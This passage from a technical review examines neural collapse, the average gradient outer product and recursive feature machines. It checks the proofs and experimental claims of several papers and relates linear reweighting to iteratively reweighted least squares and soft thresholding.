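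The correct factor also shows how fast the classes tighten near collapse. Write the features as Y + D, where D holds the small deviations of the examples from their class means. To first order, D changes P by

λ̂(A* + λ̂I)⁻¹(YᵀD + DᵀY)(A* + λ̂I)⁻¹.

Multiply this by Y on the left. The term with DᵀY vanishes because the deviations in each class add up to zero, and YYᵀ = nI simplifies the other. After rescaling with the correct κ, the new deviations are

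[n/(n + λ_map)] · [λ̂/(λ_map + λ̂)] · D.

Each layer therefore multiplies the deviations by slightly less than λ̂/(λ_map + λ̂), and the NC1 ratio by the square of that. This fraction is below 1 for any positive λ_map, so near collapse, λ̂ doesn't have to shrink as the classes grow. With λ̂ = 0.72 and λ_map = 0.36, each layer would reduce the deviations by about a third and the NC1 ratio by more than half.

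Getting close to collapse in the first place is harder. The proof requires the first AGOP step to bring the Gram matrix within λ_map/2 of YᵀY, which has norm n. With 5,000 examples per class and λ_map = 0.36, the relative error must be below 0.004 per cent. The proof achieves this by assuming that λ̂ is tiny, which for these values means roughly 10⁻⁵ times the universal constant. For a kernel exp(xᵀz/s) on vectors of length 1, λ̂ is about 1/(2s), so if the universal constant is near 1, the width s would have to be about 50,000, which makes the kernel linear for practical purposes.

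In the theorem's setting, the first layer produces nearly all of the collapse, and the later layers remove the small deviation that remains. In the experiments, collapse developed gradually over 18 layers. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues present the exponential improvement they observed as validation of the theorem. The theorem also predicts exponential improvement, but it doesn't cover the gradual change from ordinary image data to near-collapse, which is most of what the experiments showed.

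### Where the linear approximation breaks down

The experiments also had far fewer dimensions than points, contrary to the theorem's assumption. The paper argues that the overparameterized networks used in practice routinely have more features than data points, but "overparameterized" usually means having more weights than data points, which is a much weaker condition. The paper's trained networks have fully connected layers of width 512. The filter formula still holds when there are fewer dimensions than points, but some eigenvalues of A are then zero, and P removes the part of the label signal in the corresponding patterns.

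With more data, the kernel may not stay nearly linear either. In *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices*, Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar (2025) study the case where the number of points grows like d^q. In this case, researchers expect the kernel matrix to behave like a polynomial of degree q, rounded down, and earlier work had proved this for data spread uniformly over a sphere or the corners of a cube. For Gaussian data with unequal variances, Kaushik and colleagues lowered the proven limit on the degree from 2q to 4q/3, again rounded down. By raw pixel count, 50,000 CIFAR-10 images give q ≈ 1.35, which would still be in the linear range. But uneven data calls for an effective dimension based on the total variance, and this dimension is probably much smaller than the pixel count for images because neighbouring pixels are correlated.

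A more basic problem is that the proof's assumptions stop holding as the classes collapse. El Karoui expands the kernel around zero because different points are nearly orthogonal, and he cautions that real datasets may lack this property. Collapsed classes lack it because two examples of the same class have an inner product near 1. The idealized random map adds λ_map I even to a collapsed Gram matrix, which moves coinciding examples apart to a squared distance of 2λ_map. A real random map keeps coinciding examples together, so a collapsed Gram matrix still lacks the full rank that the proof assumes in every later layer. This probably makes collapse more stable in practice, but the proof doesn't describe what the algorithm does once the classes have collapsed.

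The proof also differentiates only the linear part of the kernel. For a smooth nonlinear kernel f(xᵀz/d), the gradient at a training point also has a term from that point's similarity to itself. This term points in a different direction at each training point, so the exact AGOP can have rank above C, even if the excess is small. The Laplace kernel used in most of the experiments has no gradient where its two inputs coincide.

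*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* analyzes the full gradient of a nonlinear kernel predictor, for smooth kernels and inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. With d^(p+δ) examples, where δ is between 0 and 1, the first fit captures a component of degree at most p. If that component involves all the relevant directions, one update of the recursive feature machine stretches each of them by a factor of at least √(1 + κ₀/η) relative to the irrelevant ones. Here κ₀ is the strength of the weakest relevant direction and η is a small constant that the algorithm adds to M. This supports the low-rank half of the argument without assuming a linear predictor, but the paper covers only single-output regression and does not prove that classes collapse to points.

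### Why the best kernel is a collapsed one

The second theorem of Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues needs no high-dimensional approximation. Ordinary kernel ridge regression fixes the kernel and optimizes only the coefficients α. Here, both are free. For a kernel matrix k on the N training examples, the cost is

‖Y − αk‖² + γ tr(αkαᵀ),

the squared error plus a ridge penalty on the predictor's squared norm. The matrix k must be a possible table of inner products, with ones on the diagonal and no negative entries. The theorem states that the unique optimum is k = YᵀY, which has similarity 1 within each class and 0 between classes.

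The proof can be short. For a given k, the best coefficients are Y(k + γI)⁻¹, and substituting them reduces the cost to N − S(k), where

S(k) = w₁g(λ₁) + … + w_N g(λ_N), with g(x) = x/(x + γ).

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of k, and wᵢ = ‖Yvᵢ‖² is the amount of label signal along the eigenvector vᵢ. These weights add up to N. The function g rises ever more slowly, which makes it concave, and Jensen's inequality says that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. Therefore

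S(k) ≤ N g((w₁λ₁ + … + w_Nλ_N)/N).

The sum on the right equals tr(YkYᵀ), the total similarity over all pairs of examples in the same class. There are Nn such pairs, counting both orders and each example with itself, and no similarity exceeds 1. So S(k) is at most N g(n), and the collapsed kernel reaches this bound.

To reach the bound, every similarity within a class must equal its maximum of 1, which is within-class collapse (NC1). Jensen's inequality, which applies because g is concave, must also hold with equality. All directions that carry label signal must then have the same eigenvalue, and once the classes have collapsed, this forces different classes to be orthogonal (NC2).

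For example, suppose γ = 1 and there are two classes of two examples each. A kernel that treats all four examples as unrelated gives an objective value of 2. One that treats all four as identical gives 2.4, because it doesn't distinguish the classes. The collapsed kernel gives the lowest value of the three, 1.33.

The published proof is longer and contains two slips. The first is the description of g as strictly convex, although the inequality used holds for concave functions. The second is the claim that the largest eigenvalue of k is never repeated, which is false for kernels that split into separate blocks, including the collapsed kernel. The theorem still holds. The shorter argument doesn't need the condition that k has no negative entries.

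### From the optimum to the algorithm

In an actual recursive feature machine, k can be changed only through the matrix M that weights the input directions. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues show that this restriction doesn't change the lowest value the objective can approach if the input vectors are linearly independent, because a linear map can then move the training points to any positions. But no finite M attains that value, because their kernels give every pair of points a positive similarity, and the similarity between classes approaches zero only as the distance between them goes to infinity.

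The paper connects this optimum to the algorithm's behaviour only by an informal argument. For a fixed M, the regression step finds the best coefficients. The paper then argues that the AGOP should be a good choice of M because it reduces variation in irrelevant directions, and notes that the AGOP of an exact linear fit produces the collapsed kernel. It doesn't prove that replacing M with the AGOP lowers the objective, or that repeated updates approach the optimum. Cheng and colleagues do prove convergence for a linear model with a different objective. Their regularized linear recursive feature machine converges to the unique minimum of the squared error plus a smoothed sum of singular values. This penalty favours low rank but doesn't require classes to collapse.

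The second theorem requires the ridge penalty. If γ is zero, every invertible kernel matrix fits the labels with zero loss, so collapse doesn't lower the objective further. The optimum is the same for every positive γ, however small, but the Deep RFM experiments used γ = 0, so they were not minimizing this objective over M.

The AGOP does not appear in the second theorem or its proof. When k can be chosen freely, the input data also drop out of the problem, and the solution YᵀY depends only on the labels. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues criticize the unconstrained features model for leaving out the data in the same way. Their theorem is therefore closer to the optimality results for models with weight decay than to an explanation of how gradients reshape features. The filter formula describes the AGOP's effect more directly, but it is exact only for kernels of linear-plus-identity form.

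## Do ordinary trained networks collapse this way?

Deep RFM explicitly applies the AGOP at every layer, but stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains ordinary networks on small random batches of examples, never computes an AGOP. The results for Deep RFM therefore don't show why ordinary networks collapse. To investigate this, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues split each layer of some SGD-trained networks into two parts and measured which part draws examples of the same class together.

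### Splitting a layer in two

With the singular value decomposition W = USVᵀ, a layer's output φ(Wh) becomes φ(U(SVᵀh)). The factor SVᵀ rescales the features along the layer's input directions, and U only rotates the result before the ReLU.

The square root of the weight Gram matrix WᵀW = VS²Vᵀ is VSVᵀ, which differs from SVᵀ only by the rotation V. Multiplying the features by SVᵀ or by √(WᵀW) therefore gives the same distances between examples. So SVᵀ corresponds to the AGOP step in Deep RFM, and U followed by the ReLU corresponds to the random map.

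U alone cannot change the NC1 ratio. If Σ_W and Σ_B are the covariances after multiplication by SVᵀ, then U turns them into UΣ_WUᵀ and UΣ_BUᵀ. Moving a factor from one end of a trace to the other doesn't change its value, so

tr(UΣ_WUᵀ) = tr(UᵀUΣ_W) = tr(Σ_W),

and the same holds for Σ_B. But U does affect what the ReLU does, because it determines which entries are negative. Suppose class A consists of (1, 1) and (1, −1), and class B of (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Let SVᵀ shrink the second coordinate to a tenth, and let U rotate by 45 degrees:

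| Stage | Variance within classes | Variance between classes | NC1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After SVᵀ | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| After U | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| After the ReLU | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Without the rotation, the ReLU would have left the ratio at 0.01, so the experiment treats U and the ReLU as one step.

The matrix in this example has full rank, so a later layer could undo the shrinking. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper (February 2024) that a full-rank W leaves the common measure of within-class variability unchanged. That isn't true of the ratio of traces, which a layer can lower a hundredfold by shrinking the directions in which a class varies, without erasing any of them.

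### The experiment

The researchers used a fully connected classifier with five hidden layers of 512 ReLU units, no biases, and a linear output layer. They trained it on images directly, and also as the final part of two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and a shortened VGG-11. Each of the three networks learned MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with three random seeds per combination. The loss was the squared error, with the same labels of +1 and −1 as in the Deep RFM runs. The other settings varied by network:

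| Network | Passes through the data | Learning rate | Momentum | Scale of initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 500 | 0.05 | none | 0.3 (0.2 on MNIST) |
| ResNet-18 | 300 | 0.05 | none | 0.2 |
| VGG-11 | 600 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.3 (0.2 on MNIST) |

The scale applies to the intermediate layers, and the output layer started from its default values.

Every ten passes, the researchers computed the NC1 ratio in each of the five hidden layers at the input, after SVᵀ, and after U and the ReLU. Most of the fall in the ratio occurred at SVᵀ, and the ReLU contributed little. The pattern was similar for all nine combinations of network and dataset, although the researchers show it only in graphs and don't quantify each step's share.

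This result contradicts a view that the researchers attribute to Tirer and Bruna, that the nonlinearity is what improves collapse from one layer to the next. It matches the Deep RFM result, where the random map slightly worsened the ratio. The ReLU is still necessary, because the network couldn't fit the labels without it.

For ResNet-18 and VGG-11, the measurements cover only the five added layers. A standard ResNet-18 has a single linear layer in that position, and its residual blocks were not measured. The same split would be harder to interpret in those blocks because each one adds its input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the weight matrices.

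### From the weights to the AGOP

The experiment is about weights, but Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues draw a conclusion about the AGOP. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Within a layer, SVᵀ produces most of the fall in the NC1 ratio.
2. Up to a rotation, SVᵀ is the square root of the weight Gram matrix.
3. In these networks, the weight Gram matrix correlates strongly with the square root of the AGOP at the layer's input.
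4. Therefore the AGOP is responsible for most of the within-class collapse.

Step 1 is a measurement and step 2 is algebra. For step 3, the reported average correlation at the end of training is 0.74 for both the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the fully connected network on MNIST, with standard deviations across layers and seeds of 0.17 and 0.13 respectively. The reported chance level is at most about 0.04.

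Step 4 is much less certain. In the body of the paper, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues write that their results imply the AGOP is responsible for the collapse. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2024, they write only that the right singular vectors and values "can be responsible for the majority" of within-class collapse, and that this structure is highly correlated with that of the AGOP. The evidence supports the abstract's wording better.

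Even if step 3 held exactly, a trained layer would act somewhat differently from a Deep RFM layer. If WᵀW is proportional to the square root of the AGOP, then √(WᵀW) is proportional to the fourth root of the AGOP. If the AGOP has eigenvalues 10,000 and 1 in two directions, Deep RFM multiplies the variance in the first direction by 10,000 relative to the second, while the trained layer multiplies it by only 100. The trained layer would therefore probably produce the same kind of collapse, but less of it per layer.

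### How much a correlation of 0.74 shows

A correlation of 0.74 means that one matrix accounts for about 55 per cent (0.74²) of the variation in the other's entries. The remaining 45 per cent could matter a great deal for collapse, because the correlation depends mainly on the matrices' largest eigenvalues, while collapse depends on how much variance a layer leaves in the many directions with small eigenvalues.

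The AGOP can identify the right directions but poorly predict how much collapse a layer produces. In a hypothetical example, the features have 512 dimensions, and the square root of the AGOP has eigenvalue 1 in ten of them and 0 in the other 502. The weight Gram matrix has eigenvalue 1 in the same ten directions and 0.128 in the rest, so its correlation with the square root of the AGOP is 0.74. If the classes differ only along the ten directions, and the examples within each class differ only along the others, projection onto the AGOP would make the NC1 ratio zero, while the actual weights would reduce it to 12.8 per cent of its previous value.

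However, the correlation of 0.74 may understate how well the directions agree, because using the wrong exponent lowers the correlation even if the eigenvectors are identical. The researchers used the square root of the AGOP in every layer, but the best exponent seems to depend on depth. Tansley and colleagues found that the first layer of a five-layer network trained with weight decay matched the AGOP to the power 1/5. In a balanced linear network with six weight matrices, as many as the fully connected network had, the exact exponent would rise from 1/6 in the first layer to 1/2 in the fifth.

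The chance level of 0.04 is also questionable. It is roughly the correlation between two random vectors with 512 entries, but the experiment compares matrices with non-negative eigenvalues. Such matrices tend to correlate positively even when unrelated. If two d × d matrices each act equally on r randomly chosen directions and ignore the rest, their expected correlation is about r/d. With d = 512, this is 0.02 for ten directions and 0.5 for 256. A chance level of 0.04 is therefore reasonable only if both matrices are concentrated on about 20 directions.

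A more serious problem is that the AGOP is computed from the same weights. A change in the layer's input affects the output only through Wh. By the chain rule, the AGOP at the layer's input is

AGOP = WᵀKW,

where K is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to Wh. If K were the identity, the AGOP would equal the weight Gram matrix for any W, trained or not.

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, measured how much this shared factor contributes. They trained a network on a target that depends on only five of its input coordinates, and found a correlation of 0.93 between the weight Gram matrix and the AGOP. When they replaced K with a matrix with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the correlation fell to 0.53, and the low-rank pattern in the matrix became hard to see. They report the same effect on CelebA, a dataset of face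 photographs.

Training therefore produces more alignment than the shared factor guarantees. But 0.74 is much less impressive compared with 0.53 than with 0.04. The 0.74 and 0.53 figures aren't directly comparable, since the 0.53 comes from a different task and uses the AGOP itself rather than its square root. Running the same control on the collapsed networks would give the right baseline.

### Does the AGOP shape the weights?

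*Feature learning as alignment* also gives a reason for the correlation. Let g be the gradient of the network's output with respect to Wh for one training example. A step of gradient descent changes W by a sum of terms ghᵀ, each multiplied by a number that depends on the example's error. The columns of each change to W are therefore combinations of the vectors g. Since K is the average of ggᵀ, the changes in W tend to align with K.

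To isolate the effect, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala subtracted the initial weights from the current ones and computed the correlation for the difference. It was close to 1 early in training, and higher than the correlation for the full weights in fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. Both the weights and K change to align with each other, but the changes in K don't seem to drive the early rise in the correlation.

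The link between weights and gradients is not a coincidence. But the updates to W depend on the gradients g, the features h and the errors, not on the AGOP itself. These updates could produce both the collapse and the weights' resemblance to the AGOP. If so, the AGOP would describe what the layer has learned to keep, but would not cause the collapse.

### Replacing the weights with the AGOP

One could test step 4 by multiplying the features entering a trained layer by the fourth root of the AGOP instead of SVᵀ, then measuring the NC1 ratio again. If the ratio falls about as much as it does with SVᵀ, the part of the weights that resembles the AGOP is enough to explain the collapse. A much smaller fall would mean that something else in the weights is responsible. A matrix with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors would serve as a control. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues computed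 the weights, the AGOP and the features in every layer, but they don't report this comparison.

It could fail, because the weights and the AGOP do not always agree. Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a case in which the two are nearly uncorrelated. It would also leave open how training produced the weights. To study that, one could change how closely the weights follow the AGOP during training and see whether collapse changes too. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala devised a rule that would suit this experiment, which normalizes the gradients layer by layer and greatly raises the correlation. Mallinar and colleagues penalized the AGOP directly in the loss, but their networks learned modular addition and they were not studying collapse.

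The closest existing experiment seems to be in Kumar (2026), *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* Kumar trained networks with one hidden layer to imitate a "teacher" network whose output depends on only a few input directions, then projected the trained hidden weights onto the leading eigenvectors of each network's own AGOP and refitted the output layer. In six configurations, this reduced the training loss by a factor of about 5 to 11. The leading AGOP directions therefore contain enough information for a good predictor. Kumar cautions that the projection also changes the features, so the improvement can't be credited to the new output layer alone.

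This is a regression task without classes, so the experiment can't show whether projection onto the AGOP collapses anything. Kumar also trained with an unusual optimizer, an exact version of Muon, whose step length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. The experiment does bear on step 4, because the leading AGOP directions could match the teacher's directions even though the weights were not concentrated there. This is consistent with the neural feature ansatz, which concerns the whole AGOP and not just its leading directions. But it is another reason not to infer the size of a layer's weights in every direction from a good match in a few directions.

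### The role of small initial weights

All these networks started from unusually small weights. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the weights of five layers by 0.3 multiplies the initial output by 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. Such a network has to build up nearly all of its weights during training.

To see why this matters, write the trained weights as W = W₀ + D, where W₀ is the initial matrix and D is the change. The weight Gram matrix is then

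WᵀW = DᵀD + W₀ᵀD + DᵀW₀ + W₀ᵀW₀.

The last term is close to a multiple of the identity on average, because W₀ is random. It passes on variation in every direction, including differences between examples of the same class. Scaling the initial weights by 0.3 reduces this term to 9 per cent of its usual size, and scaling by 0.2 reduces it to 4 per cent. If D is much larger than W₀, DᵀD dominates.

Small initial weights therefore raise the correlation with the AGOP and also help SVᵀ collapse the classes. Both effects occur because less of the random initialization remains in W, so it is risky to infer from their co-occurrence that one causes the other. Comparing initialization scales would be informative, but Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues describe their result as one for small initialization, and their experiment doesn't show whether SVᵀ would dominate with larger initial weights.

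The ansatz may extend further. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala started several networks from large weights, and in most cases the ordinary correlation approached the correlation for D by the end of training, as D came to dominate. Strong weight decay can also remove the initial weights. Mallinar and colleagues studied the ansatz with standard initialization. In their settings, weight decay alone shrinks every weight by 0.1 per cent per step, which would leave about 37 per cent of an initial weight after 1,000 steps.

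### Class means in the intermediate layers

Deep neural collapse also requires the class-mean geometry (NC2). In the networks that Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues trained, this geometry developed strongly only in the last layer. Deep RFM produced both properties, so it shows more of deep neural collapse than the ordinary networks it is meant to explain.

The researchers attribute the difference to initialization. Earlier studies that found the geometry in intermediate layers, including the one by Parker and colleagues, used large initial weights. They argue that with small initial weights, training favours weights of such low rank that the class means can't spread out fully. If they are right, full deep neural collapse doesn't occur under the conditions where the ansatz holds best.

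The exponent may also contribute. With an exact linear fit, any positive power of the AGOP merges the examples of each class, but only the square root is guaranteed to put different classes at right angles. In the earlier case of two classes at (1, 0) and (1, 1), the fourth root leaves the points about 66 degrees apart. A trained layer that behaves like the fourth root would therefore merge the examples within each class without putting the class means at right angles. This argument is exact only for linear predictors, and nobody seems to have tested it in trained networks.

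### Other losses, tasks and architectures

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the split into SVᵀ and U, or independently tested the step from the weights to the AGOP. Researchers have continued to study collapse in similar networks but have measured other things.

Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, used a standard initialization to train fully connected networks that also had five hidden layers of width 512. On MNIST, the NC1 ratio of the last-layer features fell below 0.01, so small initial weights aren't necessary for collapse in the last layer. Rupa didn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the ReLU.

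The loss function strongly affected collapse in Rupa's experiments. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the ratio stayed above 0.076 for 600 passes through the data, even though the network classified every training image correctly from the tenth pass on. Rupa reached stronger collapse by switching to the squared loss after 200 passes. In theory, cross-entropy also leads to collapse eventually, so 600 passes may have been too few. The 2024 experiment used only the squared loss, and its result may not hold for networks that collapse this slowly.

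Regression has no classes, so *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) defines collapse by the share of feature variance outside the leading t directions, where t is the number of target values. This share became small in several layers before the output, in both eight-layer fully connected networks and ResNets. In the collapsed layers, the leading input directions of the weights also lined up with the leading directions of the features. This fits the idea that the right singular vectors select what a layer keeps, but the paper's criteria for collapse don't involve the network's gradients.

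Rangamani and Unal also found that collapse in their networks required weight decay. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues list no weight decay among their training settings, so they probably used none. Small initial weights may have had an effect similar to weight decay.

Evidence from language models covers only the correlation between weights and AGOP. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala measured this correlation in the attention layers of a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, but they didn't test whether those layers cause any collapse.

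## Why does repeated reweighting produce low rank?

In Deep RFM, low rank came from the small number of classes. A recursive feature machine that repeats the fit and the AGOP reweighting many times can reduce the rank further by suppressing directions that its first predictor used only slightly. The linear version is simple enough to show exactly how this happens.

### Linear recursive feature machines

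The linear recursive feature machine (linear RFM), which Radhakrishnan and colleagues analysed in 2024, uses predictors of the form f(x) = WMx. The matrix M reweights the input directions, W acts on the reweighted inputs, and the predictor as a whole is the matrix Z = WM. M starts as the identity, and each round has two steps:

1. Find the W with the smallest sum of squared entries for which Z = WM fits the training data exactly.
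2. Compute the AGOP of this predictor, which is ZᵀZ, and set M to (ZᵀZ)^α.

M multiplies the inputs here, so the square root in Deep RFM corresponds to α = 1/2. The training data can be any linear measurements of Z. If these measurements are some of Z's entries, the task is matrix completion, which means filling in the missing ones.

Reweighting changes which linear predictor Z has the smallest W, but every Z remains available as long as M is invertible, because W = ZM⁻¹ produces it. If v is a unit eigenvector of M with eigenvalue m, the direction v contributes ‖Zv‖²/m² to the squared Frobenius norm of W. A direction that the predictor uses little gets a small m, so using it in the next round requires a larger W. The next fit tends to use it even less, and m falls again. This depends on step 1 favoring a small W. If step 1 could return any exact fit, changing M would have no effect.

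Consider again the single training example with input (3, 1) and target 10. With one output, the AGOP already has rank one after the first fit, so the version of linear RFM for sparse regression, which looks for predictors that use few inputs, keeps only the diagonal and gives each coordinate its own weight. The first fit is Z = (3, 1). From then on, the ratio of the second coefficient to the first follows the rule

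new ratio = (old ratio)^(4α) / 3.

With α = 1/4, the coefficients go from (3, 1) to (3.21, 0.36) and (3.29, 0.12), and approach (10/3, 0). With α = 1/2, the ratio of the second coefficient to the first falls faster, from 1/3 to 1/27 and then 1/2,187. With α = 1/8, the ratio settles at 1/9, so the predictor keeps using both coordinates.

### The penalty on singular values

These outcomes follow from a general result about the fixed points of linear RFM, the predictors that another round leaves unchanged. Radhakrishnan and colleagues add a small constant ε to the eigenvalues of the AGOP, so M = (ZᵀZ + εI)^α is always invertible. The fit then minimizes ‖ZM⁻¹‖² with M held constant, and the gradient of this cost with respect to Z is

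2ZM⁻² = 2Z(ZᵀZ + εI)^(−2α).

This matrix has the same singular vectors as Z, and it replaces each singular value σ of Z by 2σ/(σ² + ε)^(2α). Now compare a penalty ψ(σ₁) + ψ(σ₂) + … on the singular values of Z. Its gradient also has the singular vectors of Z, and its singular values are ψ′(σ). The two gradients agree, apart from a constant factor, if

ψ′(σ) = σ/(σ² + ε)^(2α).

A fixed point of linear RFM is therefore a critical point of this penalty among the predictors that fit the data. For very small ε, the slope is σ^(1−4α), which gives these penalties:

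| α | Slope ψ′(σ) | Penalty ψ(σ) | Sum over singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | σ²/2 | half the sum of squares (no reweighting) |
| 1/4 | 1 | σ | nuclear norm |
| 1/2 | 1/σ | log σ | log-determinant |
| 1 | 1/σ³ | −1/(2σ²) | negative power |

The penalty's slope near zero determines whether a small singular value disappears. With the sum of squares, the slope approaches zero as σ shrinks, so removing the last bit of a direction barely lowers the penalty. With the nuclear norm, the slope stays constant, and with larger α it grows without limit. For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has the same sum of squares as a rank-one matrix with singular value √2, but its nuclear norm is 2 rather than 1.41.

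The result describes the points where the algorithm can stop but doesn't show that it reaches one. With α = 1/4, the smoothed penalty is strictly convex, so there is only one critical point, but with larger α there can be several, and the algorithm may stop at a poor one.

The value 1/4 also connects to trained networks, because a layer that satisfies the neural feature ansatz with the square root multiplies its input by the fourth root of the AGOP. In two-layer linear networks, the resulting nuclear-norm penalty matches a bias that researchers had already derived from small weights.

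### Iteratively reweighted least squares

With P = M⁻², the two steps are iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS). Each round minimizes tr(PZᵀZ) subject to the data and then sets P = (ZᵀZ + εI)^(−2α). Statisticians were using IRLS for robust regression by the 1970s, and others later adapted it to sparse vectors and low-rank matrices. Users of IRLS usually specify the exponent p of the penalty σ^p instead of α, where p = 2 − 4α.

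Existing convergence proofs for IRLS therefore apply to linear RFM with α between 1/4 and 1/2. Values of α above 1/2 correspond to negative p. Radhakrishnan and colleagues knew of only one earlier use of negative p in linear regression and none in matrix completion.

They argue that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence and is substantial evidence that the AGOP is a major part of feature learning in deep networks. This seems too strong. The AGOP of a linear predictor is ZᵀZ, so any algorithm that computes its weights from the square of the current solution uses the AGOP, whether or not it was designed to. The equivalence proves that AGOP reweighting favours low rank when an algorithm applies it explicitly, but not that gradient descent applies it in a nonlinear network.

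### Reweighting as soft thresholding

Exact fitting makes little sense when the data are noisy. Cheng and colleagues replaced it with ridge regression, which minimizes

‖WMX − Y‖²/(2n) + (λ/2)‖W‖²,

and used α = 1/4. In their model, the targets are y = Ex + noise, where E is a low-rank matrix, and the inputs x have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

With unlimited data, the first fit is E/(1 + λ), a slightly shrunken copy of the true matrix. This first fit is ordinary ridge regression, and it already finds the relevant subspace. The later updates only rescale directions, separating the strong ones from the weak ones.

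Each direction follows its own recursion. Let s be the strength of a direction, meaning the corresponding singular value of E, and let f_t be the strength that the predictor gives it after t updates. For ε close to zero,

f₀ = s/(1 + λ) and f_{t+1} = s f_t/(f_t + λ).

With λ = 0.1, three directions of different strengths develop as follows:

| True strength s | First fit | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates | Limit |
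|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.9 |
| 0.15 | 0.136 | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0 |

Setting f_{t+1} equal to f_t gives f = 0 or f = s − λ. A direction stronger than λ ends at s − λ, and a weaker one shrinks to zero. Statisticians call this soft thresholding. The first ridge fit shrinks every direction by the same 9 per cent, which leaves the rank unchanged. Repeated reweighting instead subtracts 0.1 from each strength, stopping at zero.

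Directions converge quickly unless s is near the threshold. Close to its limit, each update multiplies a strong direction's remaining error by λ/s and a weak direction's strength by s/λ. A direction exactly at the threshold, s = 0.1, follows f_t = 1/(11 + 10t), so its strength is still 0.009 after ten updates and 0.001 after a hundred.

Thresholding is useful because noise produces many weak directions. With 50 inputs, 50 outputs, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 1,000 examples, noise alone should create singular values of up to about 0.22, according to random matrix theory. A threshold of 0.3 would remove nearly all of them, but it would also subtract 0.3 from the singular value of every real direction. Cheng and colleagues prove that this reduction is never more than λ.

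Raising α from 1/4 to 1/2 changes the recursion to f_{t+1} = s f_t²/(f_t² + λ), and a direction survives only if s is at least 2√λ, or about 0.63 for λ = 0.1. A direction of strength 0.7 ends at 0.5, while one of strength 0.6 disappears. With α = 1/4, they would end at 0.6 and 0.5. Strong directions lose less with the larger α. For example, one of strength 2 loses only 0.05 instead of 0.1. A larger α thus separates the directions to keep from those to drop more sharply, but it also makes mistakes more harmful.

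The threshold is sharp only if √ε is much smaller than λ. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a direction of strength 0.05 settles near 0.025 instead of vanishing. For any positive ε, weak directions become very small but never reach zero, so the predictor has exactly the same rank as E and is only approximately low-rank.

For class labels, strongly favoring low rank can interfere with neural collapse. Class-mean geometry (NC2) requires C − 1 equally strong directions for C classes, and thresholding might remove the direction that distinguishes a rare class from the others.

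### Does sampling error build up?

With a finite sample, the first fit contains errors. Each update uses the previous fit to set the new weights and then refits the same data, so the errors could in principle reinforce one another.

Cheng and colleagues make the assumptions above and also assume that the inputs and noise don't have heavy tails. They prove that if the number of examples n is at least a constant times the dimension d, then with high probability both M and the predictor stay within a constant times √(d/n) of their unlimited-data values in every round. This bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, and four times as much data halves it.

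The proof works because later updates shrink existing errors. Suppose sampling adds an error δ in each round, and the update multiplies the old error by at most ρ < 1. The total error then never exceeds δ(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = δ/(1 − ρ). Cheng and colleagues show that ρ is at most λ/(λ + √ε) near the fixed point. With λ = 0.3 and ε = 0.04, the values in one of their simulations, this bound is 0.6 and the total error is at most 2.5δ. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 0.99 and the total error is at most about 100δ. The guarantee is therefore weak when the algorithm is close to exact soft thresholding.

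An earlier paper, *Precise asymptotics of reweighted least-squares algorithms for linear diagonal networks* (Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar, 2024), avoids the problem by drawing new data for every round. It studies sparse regression in which each coordinate has its own weight v, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. In this limit, each fitted coefficient behaves like the true coefficient plus Gaussian noise, multiplied by v²/(v² + cλ), where c changes from round to round. The recursion of Cheng and colleagues has the same kind of filter. The paper found that a good reweighting rule needs only a few rounds, even when all the rounds together use fewer examples than there are coordinates. Its theorem covers α = 1/4, but covers α = 1/2 only if the weights are capped, although simulations without the cap often agreed with the predictions.

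Cheng and colleagues also tested real data that violate their assumptions. In one task, the model predicted a missing word from the surrounding words, and in another it identified a gene that the researchers had removed from a cell's expression profile. Each task had 20,000 input coordinates and about a billion examples. The distance from a large-sample reference still fell roughly as 1/√n.

Later updates changed the learned features considerably in these experiments. For RPL10A, a ribosomal protein gene, the nearest gene after one update had a cosine similarity of only 0.14. After five updates, the five nearest genes were also ribosomal protein genes, with similarities of about 0.96. Rescaling fixed directions can change such similarities, but the directions may also have rotated, because the exact theory rules out rotation only when inputs vary equally in every direction. On a collection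 of news articles, later updates also lowered the test error below that of the first ridge fit.

### Matrix completion

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested linear RFM on matrix completion, using random 100 × 100 and 200 × 200 matrices with ranks 5, 10 and 15. They scaled each matrix so that the mean square of its entries was 1, revealed a random subset of the entries, and measured the mean squared error on the rest. They counted a method as successful if this error stayed below 0.001 across five random draws.

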